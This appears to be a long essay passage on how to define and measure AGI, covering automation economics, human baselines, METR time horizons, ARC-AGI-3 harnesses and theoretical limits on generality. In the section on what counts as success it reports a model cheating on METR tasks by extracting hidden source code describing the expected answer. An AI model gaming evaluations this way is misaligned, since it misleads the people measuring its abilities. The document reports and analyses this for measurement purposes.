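Software engineering is a recent example of work changing within a single job. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work before AI tools arrived. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and neither has shrunk. Earlier programming tools each raised productivity almost tenfold, yet employment in the field grew by a factor of roughly 10,000 because people wanted so much more software. Narayanan expects effort in many professions to move from doing the work to deciding and evaluating. Jones (2026) gives a smaller example of this shift in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

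None of this shows that people would keep the new work if a machine met the full-automation target. Deciding what to build and evaluating the result are cognitive tasks, so the machine would have to do them too. Farm workers could move into offices because a tractor cannot do office work. The historical record consists entirely of such narrower machines, so Togelius needs some other reason to think that people would again find other work if a machine could learn whatever they could.

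### Working alongside a better machine

People might keep their jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or conduct 20 interviews, while a person can write one report or conduct one interview. In the time the machine takes to conduct an interview, it could write five reports, whereas the person could write only one in the time she takes. She therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in interviews, and an hour that she spends interviewing frees enough machine time for five more reports.

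Her pay depends on what machine time costs. At $400 an hour, a machine interview costs $20, so she can earn up to $20 an hour by interviewing but only $4 by writing reports. If machine time falls to $20 an hour, she can still find work, but it pays at most $1 an hour, which is too little to live on. A machine can therefore outperform people without replacing them, and if it does replace them, the reason may be that it became cheaper to run, not that it became more capable.

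*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computing power, or "compute". His definition requires only that each task be feasible to automate, and some tasks may need so much compute that people go on doing them. He then assumes that compute grows without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to his paper in *Discussion* and commend his economic definition of AGI for making rigorous discussion possible.

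Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He shows that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If machines wrote only reports and people did all the interviews, more compute would produce more reports but no more interviews. An economy that needed both would have to use machines for interviews as well.

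People can go on working beside the machines, but they earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages still end up no lower than before AGI, because people could always form a separate economy without AGI and earn what they used to. Competition for land or energy could push wages below that level. Output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

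That could take a great deal of hardware. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for one human brain and, from a 2023 source, 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. By those figures, the world's eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of its computers.

Applying Restrepo's result to the ten-task example reverses the earlier answer. Suppose machines also learn the tenth task, and there is enough compute to make 9,900 units. People's 100 hours on that task add 100 more, so people earn at most 1% of the income. The machines' share of the current basket rises from close to zero when they can do nine tasks to 99% when they can do all ten.

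Machines can therefore come to do most of the current basket of tasks. Growth would then no longer depend on human labour, which would matter enormously. But the machines' share of spending on the basket is a poor measure of progress. A share near zero might mean that the machines are useless, or that they do every task but one so cheaply that nobody spends much on those tasks.

### Work that people want a person to do

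Some work has value because a person does it. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people still pay to watch human players who would lose to a chess program on a phone. Customers pay extra for handmade furniture. Someone who is dying may want the company of a person who can feel what they are going through. Many people believe only a human should sentence someone to prison.

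Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a tireless AI therapist with perfect knowledge of the patient, available at any hour, and doubts that anyone would still insist on a human one. His argument is persuasive when people care about the result, and tastes may change as results improve. Parents who want a human doctor today might not want one if an AI system saved many more children. But no amount of compute would make a chess program human, and spectators at a human tournament pay to see what a human can do.

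If useful tasks include those whose description requires a human worker, a machine that does all of them must be the human chess player as well as play chess, which is a contradiction. Leaving out such tasks easily avoids this and makes the full-automation target narrower but consistent. Being human is not a cognitive skill that the machine has failed to learn. Similarly, a perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth less than the original because Vermeer did not paint it, not because of any flaw in the copyist's technique.

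The exclusion needs limits, or people could use it to protect any job they liked. One test is whether customers would want their money back if they found out afterwards that a machine had done the work. People who bought tickets for a human chess final probably would, while most people who paid for a tax return probably wouldn't. Mann's Economic Turing Test can't make this distinction, because it ends before the employer finds out that the worker is an AI.

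The narrower target is also less useful for predicting employment. As other work became cheap, people might spend most of their money on performances, care and craft by other people. A machine could then do every cognitive task the target includes while humans still did most paid work.

The open list also can't be written down, even without the tasks that must be done by a human, because it includes tasks that don't exist yet, so no test could show that a machine can do everything on it. This version of the target would matter more than any other, because a machine that met it would leave people no advantage in any work they might invent. But anyone who claimed to have built such a machine would be predicting how it would do on future tasks.

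### Fixing the target

The simplest way to get a definite target is to choose a date. The 90% threshold that Aguilera Briones describes does this by counting only roles that existed in 2025. Neither a job invented in 2027 nor a fall in the price of an old one would affect it. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because people change what they buy when prices change. They deal with it by stating which year's shopping basket they use, and sometimes they also average the results for old and new baskets. Averaging wouldn't help in the ten-task example, where the two answers are 90% and almost nothing, because the average of about 45% would describe neither.

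A basket of tasks fixed at one date becomes less useful as it ages. If machines could do every task in the 2025 basket in 2028, we would learn a good deal about the economy of 2028. The same achievement in 2075 might be as uninformative as the fact that tractors can do the farm work of 1800.

Another approach is to test how fast a machine learns. Whenever a new useful task appeared, the machine would have to learn to do it well at least as quickly as a human trainee, with similar instructions and practice. This answers Togelius, since a machine that passed would be ready for the work people invented in response to it. Examiners could use tasks from O\*NET updates, like the one that added drone tasks, as long as the tasks appeared after the system's training ended. No sample of new tasks could prove that the machine would learn every future one, but employers hire people on the same kind of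 evidence.

The result would depend heavily on how quickly new kinds of work appear and how quickly machines learn them. Suppose that 2% of working hours each year go to kinds of work that did not exist the year before, and that machines need three years to learn each kind. At any given time, machines would then be able to do most of the work, but about 6% of it by hours would still require people. If that new work limited how much the rest of the economy could produce, people could earn far more than 6% of all income from it.

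## Which humans must the machine match, and under what conditions?

A test of how fast a machine learns compares it with a human trainee, so someone has to choose the trainee. A law graduate will probably learn contract work faster than someone who left school at sixteen. Most definitions of AGI leave this choice open. Fletcher and Khan point out that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each refer to the best person at a task, a person picked at random, an average of all humanity or many people together.

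### From the typical adult to the best expert

Suppose a contract contains 20 mistakes and a machine finds 15 of them. The table gives invented scores for six human baselines, where a baseline is the person or group a tester compares the machine with, including their tools, time and pay.

| Human baseline | Mistakes found | Does the machine match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 3 | Yes |
| Well-educated adult | 6 | Yes |
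| Working commercial lawyer | 14 | Yes |
| Best specialist | 18 | No |
| Team of specialists | 19 | No |
| Working lawyer who uses the machine | 17 | No |

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, uses a baseline close to the typical adult. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The organisation first tried them on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. A recent proposal to score AI in ten cognitive domains uses the "well-educated adult" instead.

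A working professional is harder to match. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even a later version of the model that had outplayed the public. But the two tests use different tasks, so the choice of people to compare the models with explains only part of the difference in results.

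METR's work allows a cleaner comparison, because we can ask how long two kinds of people would take to do the same tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals in software, machine learning or security who have about five years' experience on average but, like new hires, know little about the particular project. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says a generally skilled programmer can take up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, a tenfold gap equals about 13 months of progress. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that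 METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a much higher milestone called "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must at least match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That standard is useful for judging whether AI could take over scientific research, where a few outstanding people probably account for much of the progress. It is too high for predicting AI's effect on most jobs. A firm that wants a contract checked, for example, compares the machine with the lawyer it would otherwise hire, who is seldom the best in the world.

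Teams do much valuable work, and their members work in parallel and catch one another's mistakes. A firm can run many copies of a model at once, so it seems fair to compare a team with a group of copies and a single worker with a single copy.

The last baseline in the table, a person who uses AI, rises whenever the machine improves. The lawyer can take the machine's 15 findings and add two of her own. The machine alone will match her only when she has nothing to add, or when her overruling it does more harm than good. Many professionals now work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. A professional with "the usual tools" would therefore have a great deal of AI, so anyone comparing machines with people has to say which tools the people may use.

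### Comparing one machine with a whole species

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can", as efficiently as a human can. No human has that ability. Some people can learn to conduct an orchestra and others to prove theorems in topology, but hardly anyone could learn both to a professional standard, along with everything else that people do. The standard of "anything humans can do" therefore compares one system with the combined abilities of the whole species.

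The share of people who match this composite falls quickly as tasks are added. If there are ten tasks and ability at each is independent of ability at the others, the chance that a randomly chosen person is above the median on all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Real abilities tend to correlate, which raises the share. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation.

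| Correlation between tasks | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The figure for 0.5 arises because scores with that correlation behave like the differences between ten random numbers and an eleventh drawn from the same distribution. All ten differences are positive only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which happens one time in 11.

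The median is also a low bar. If tasks were independent, we would expect about one person alive to be in the top 1% on a given five of them (8 billion × 0.01^5 = 0.8) and nobody to be in the top 1% on all ten. Correlation would again raise these numbers, but a machine that matched the best expert in every field would still have a breadth of skill that no person has ever had, so calling it "human-level" would be misleading. The label would also be misleading for a definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives as machines outperforming humans at every task.

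The composite is still a suitable comparison for automation. An economy employs specialists, so a system that replaces all of them must match accountants at accounting and translators at translating. The full-automation target is coherent on this reading, although it requires abilities well beyond any individual's. A definition of a machine with the abilities of one ordinary person would need a much lower bar.

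Some measurements also use the composite. For each level of a game, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. METR similarly averages only the times of people who succeeded. Both methods compare the machine with people who completed the task, which is stricter than comparing it with everyone who tried.

People can make the opposite mistake by crediting one machine with what several have done. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed the solution within days of claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. A company buying AI might not care which model does what, but a definition that refers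 to "a system" should state whether a collection of models counts as one.

### How often the machine must succeed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR runs an AI model several times on tasks whose human completion times it knows or has estimated, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve predicts the model would succeed half the time. The model's success rate can still vary widely between tasks of that length. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

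A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, but Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours. Few employers would accept even an 80% success rate from a payroll clerk, since one payslip in five would be wrong. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

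The gap is wider on the work that AI companies do themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests at OpenAI, Naam calculates that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. The length of research task these systems can do therefore ranges from minutes to hours, depending on the success rate required.

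In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is far beyond the earlier figures, but a headline about "a week's worth" of work is incomplete without a success rate and the kind of work involved. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

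### What counts as success

Even with the success rate fixed, a tester has to decide which successes to count. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
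|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The usual rule seems the most sensible for comparison with people, since an examiner would fail a candidate who stole the answers. But the rule may understate what the model could do if it were unable to cheat, because it might have succeeded honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated.

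The tests were also running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, we could not tell whether the model matched a human baseline of, say, 20 hours, even if that baseline were precisely chosen.

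### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

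Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this too.

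Which score is fair to compare with people depends on the purpose of the comparison. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. But people playing the games remember their earlier reasoning without having to write it down, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning imposes a disadvantage that people don't face. For automation, the Provider Adapter result seems more relevant, because a firm would buy the model with whatever software makes it work best. However, extra software can make it unfair to compare the model with an unaided person. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize warns that the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

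### Better but dearer, worse but cheaper

If a machine does a job better, faster and more cheaply than a person, it "outperforms" the person on any reading of the Charter definition. It is harder to say whether a machine outperforms a lawyer if its legal opinions are slightly better but cost $50,000 each instead of $5,000. The machine has the greater ability, but nobody would use it for ordinary work.

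A machine that is less reliable than a person can still be cheaper to use. Suppose a person charges *h* for a job, and a machine costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*. Checking the machine's result costs *k*, and a person redoes every failure. Trying the machine first then costs *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average, which is less than *h* whenever *c* + *k* is less than *ph*.

Suppose a person charges $500 for a task, and a machine costs $5 but succeeds only half the time. If the person redoes the failed tasks, using the machine saves money as long as each check costs less than $245. The average cost is $355 with $100 checks and $555 with $300 checks, so in the second case the firm should not use the machine, even though its price is a hundredth of the person's. This calculation assumes that the checks catch every failure, so the machine's low price is little help when one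 missed mistake could bring down a bridge.

METR has tried to put ability and cost on one scale. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and a machine would achieve the same improvement. The machine achieves more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones, so whether a machine matches people can depend on how much is spent. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human figure is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.

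The cost of a person's work depends on what the tester includes. ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain during an attempt would cost 0.067 cents, about 1/19,000 as much. The first figure is more relevant to automation because employers have to pay wages.

Price changes can also affect whether a machine counts as matching humans, even when its abilities barely change. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models came out about ten weeks apart. A definition that includes cost therefore needs a date, just as a basket of tasks does.

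### Is "human-level" a property of a machine?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI. People differ by education, culture and tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare or how to combine the results. Choosing a representative person would not solve this, he argues, because human competence is not general either. People are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a computer. He concludes that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison".

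A machine could stop being human-level without changing, if schools improved or workers got better software. This supports his view, because it shows that whether a machine is human-level depends partly on the people it is compared with and the tools they have.

Comparisons can still be definite. Whether a woman is taller than the average Norwegian depends on other people's heights, but the question has a definite answer. James Watt sold steam engines by comparing them with horses. Horses vary a great deal, but engineers later fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so they can now rate an engine without measuring a horse. Similarly, a tester can record how a stated group of lawyers performed on a stated set of contracts and keep using that score after the lawyers retire.

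Majumdar's own mathematics allows for this. He treats AGI as a claim about an agent relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The claim has a definite meaning only once someone specifies all four. He also gives two ways to combine results, either as the average performance across tasks or as the highest standard that the agent meets on all but a small fraction, δ, of them. A machine that does 80% of tasks perfectly and scores zero on the rest averages 0.8, but if δ is 10%, it scores zero by the second method.

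The horsepower comparison is weaker for AGI as a whole, because power is a single quantity and human ability may not be. With a stated baseline, researchers can settle whether a machine matches commercial lawyers at checking contracts. Someone must still choose how to combine that result with thousands of others, and Majumdar is right that nothing about humans determines the choice. This is tolerable in practice as long as people state the choice before they see the results.

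### What a complete comparison has to specify

ARC Prize and METR state most of the conditions that the Charter definition leaves out. The table sets their choices side by side.

| Condition | ARC-AGI-3 | METR's original time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules | Mostly self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks |
| People | Members of the public who completed the level | Skilled professionals new to the project who completed the task |
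| Tools | No code interpreter or scratch pad for people; a named harness for the model | Generally the same for people and models |
| Standard | Completing levels, and the number of actions used | 50% or 80% predicted success; cheating normally counts as failure |
| Cost | Reported beside the score | Not part of the measure |

A complete comparison must also specify a date, how much human help the machine may receive, and how to combine results across tasks. For the Charter definition, the test could be whether one named system, working without human help, meets the standard of professionals with five years' experience on tasks that make up more than half of a sample weighted by 2025 pay. The professionals would have ordinary office software but no AI. The system would have to succeed at least as often as they do on each task it gets credit for, and cost no more than their wages. Someone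 else could reasonably compare the same machine with the best specialists, or let the professionals use AI, and reach the opposite verdict.

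## Can any system be fully general, and does automation require it?

A machine that matched the best specialist at every job would be more general than any person, but it would still fail at some problems. Several researchers argue that no system can be fully general, and some conclude that AGI is a flawed goal. Their argument applies to automating useful work only if that work requires full generality. The most demanding definition of generality is a mathematical measure called universal intelligence.

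### A score across every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
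- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

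Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple environments more weight in order to reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in every environment scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions have earned rewards.

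Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest a substitute for K that also counts running time, which would let testers estimate the score from a sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also treats the original score as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

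The score also depends on the language in which the programs are written, formally called the "reference machine", a computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter consider this difference small for reasonable machines. But the weights shrink exponentially as K grows, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

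Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far an unusual choice of reference machine can distort the score. For any agent that always starts with the same action, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and the maximum reward after any other first action. Some reference machine describes this environment so briefly that it carries 99.9% of the weight, so the agent scores at most 0.001, however well it does in other environments. This is true even of AIXI, a hypothetical ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They also proved that any strategy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, gets almost the top score on some machine.

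Those machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but researchers have not found a principled way to exclude them. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Universal intelligence therefore depends on a choice of weights, as "most valuable work" does, though for work economists can at least base the weights on data about hours and earnings.

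### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem seems to rule out general problem-solvers. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 for algorithms that search for good solutions by trying one option at a time. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states that any two such algorithms perform equally well, by any measure, when averaged over all possible problems on a given search space. The algorithms must be deterministic and never try the same option twice. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that the sets of options and outcomes must be finite and every problem must count equally.

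Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, each of which may hold a prize, and a searcher can open two. One searcher always opens A and then B. The other opens B first, then C if B held a prize or A if it didn't. The table shows how many prizes each finds.

| Boxes that hold prizes | A, then B | B, then C or A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
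| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

The second searcher responds to what she finds but gains nothing on average. Whether or not B holds a prize, C holds one in half of the remaining arrangements, so she learns nothing about C by opening B.

Now suppose that B and C always match, which leaves four arrangements. The first searcher still averages 1 prize, but the second averages 1.25. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all algorithms tie if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the contents of the boxes always gives another problem in the set. The four arrangements don't meet this condition, because shuffling can break the match between B and C. Igel and Toussaint add that practical problems are unlikely to meet it either.

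However, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not by itself establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm has to suit the structure that exists. If B and C always differed, for example, the second searcher would average only 0.75 prizes and do worse than the first.

Useful tasks share a lot of structure. Accountants, nurses and programmers work in the same physical world, use the same few languages and serve people with similar needs. The No Free Lunch theorems therefore don't rule out one system doing all their work, but they imply that it would need assumptions suited to this world and would do badly on many problems that nobody is paid to solve.

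### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), as Majumdar does, that even humans are not general. They say people think otherwise because an educated adult can do many different things and humanity as a whole seems able to specialise in anything. But the average adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster, and even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They argue that evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistook that range of abilities for generality because they cannot see what lies outside it.

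LeCun had already made this argument in public. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues summarize the objection as the claim that brains are general in the sense that a Turing machine is, since they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

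Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ, but we can infer little about useful work from what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could follow any computer program by hand, but a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years at one step a second. A laptop is also general in this sense, if we ignore its limited memory, and nobody considers laptops intelligent for that reason.

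The "tiny fraction" argument is no more helpful. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 20 bits, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these assignments have no pattern. No system of realistic size, human or machine, can learn more than a tiny fraction of them, so that fraction doesn't tell us whether a system could do an accountant's work.

### Which objections affect automation?

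Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. The table applies some of their objections to the full-automation target.

| Definition | Their objection | Does it affect the full-automation target? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment | No, because useful tasks are a small and structured subset |
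| DeepMind's levels | Not feasible, because directly performing so many tasks would take more than finite resources | Not for existing tasks, which the human workforce already does with finite resources |
| The abilities of a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human thinking is not general | No, this concerns the word "general" |
| The Charter definition | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing | Yes, unless the target fixes a date |

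Their case on feasibility also includes the argument that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This argument doesn't apply to a finite list of tasks, and it leaves out the skills that tasks share. A machine that learns to read contracts has already learned much of what it needs to read insurance claims.

Goldfeder and colleagues call a definition "not consistent" if it claims generality but covers only a limited range of tasks. They object to the Charter's wording for this reason, since it covers only work with economic value. But a misleading name doesn't make a target contradictory. They reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, since people who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that machines can't do the work.

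The objection about assessment is stronger, because testing a system on every task would be very expensive, even if the list of tasks were fixed at a particular date. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns, and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal in place of AGI.

### Doing a task and learning it

Their preference builds on a 2019 definition by François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark. In the passage Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the test differs from what it practised. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge both process 90% of insurance claims correctly, one after 50 practice claims and the other after 50,000. They are equally skilled,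 but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Legg and Hutter give an example of the same difference. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. An employer whose rules never change might be happy with a system like Deep Blue. She pays for correct claims and has no reason to value a machine less because it already knew the work or had practised it extensively. A machine that had memorised how to do every existing job could therefore meet a fixed version of the full-automation target and still be unintelligent by Chollet's definition.

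The alternative suggested earlier, requiring a machine to learn any job as fast as a human trainee, removes the need to write down every task, because testers can draw a random sample from a list of jobs. If a machine passed for all 300 jobs in a sample, we could be about 95% confident that it would pass for at least 99% of the jobs on the list (0.99^300 is about 0.05). However, someone still has to choose the list, and it leaves out future jobs.

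"As fast" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to time or to the number of practice cases. A machine might need 10,000 cases where a person needs 100, but get through them in an hour while the person takes three months. Time matters more in programming, where practice cases are easy to produce and a computer can check the answers. The number of cases matters more when each one is a real patient or a company merger.

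For many jobs, the test is stricter than automation requires, because what one copy of a machine learns can be passed on to all the others. Suppose teaching a machine a job costs $50 million, far more than training a person. That is $50 per worker if a million people do the job, but $500,000 per worker if only a hundred do, in which case firms may prefer to keep the people. Machines that learn slowly could therefore automate most work, measured in hours, but rare and new jobs would need machines that learn quickly and cheaply.

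### What the relativity results rule out

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks and their probabilities, and counts an agent as AGI only if it meets nine conditions. It must succeed across a broad range of tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals by itself, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. Majumdar also presents a series of theorems about the limits of AGI, but their proofs justify less damaging conclusions than the theorems suggest.

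Majumdar's most basic result is that the same agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof is correct and needs only an agent that does one task well and another badly. He concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks. A forecast about the 2025 basket of tasks would meet his requirement.

A second theorem, on fragility, shows that a change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI, but it requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and a machine currently fails on none, more than 10% of the mix has to shift to tasks it can't do. The paper's summary says that "arbitrarily small" changes can be enough, but this is true only for a machine already close to the limit. Similarly, the proof that universal robustness is impossible works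 only if the definition allows no failures.

Majumdar also derives a limit on evidence about transfer, or how much practice on some tasks improves performance on others. If an agent practises on *n* random tasks and its final state contains an amount of information *I* about them, the gap between its average score on those tasks and its expected score on new ones is, on average, at most √(2*I*/*n*). With *n* at 10,000 and *I* at 50, the gap is at most 0.1. He infers that observed gains are unreliable evidence of broad transfer when *I* is small. The formula seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a smaller *I* means a smaller gap. It also applies only when the new tasks come from the same mix as the practice tasks, so it sets no limit on transfer to other kinds of work.

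Another theorem helps the full-automation target. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score an agent can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to show that no standard of AGI can hold for every weighting. But the "all" version of the target is an exception, because weights don't matter when a machine must pass every task on a fixed list.

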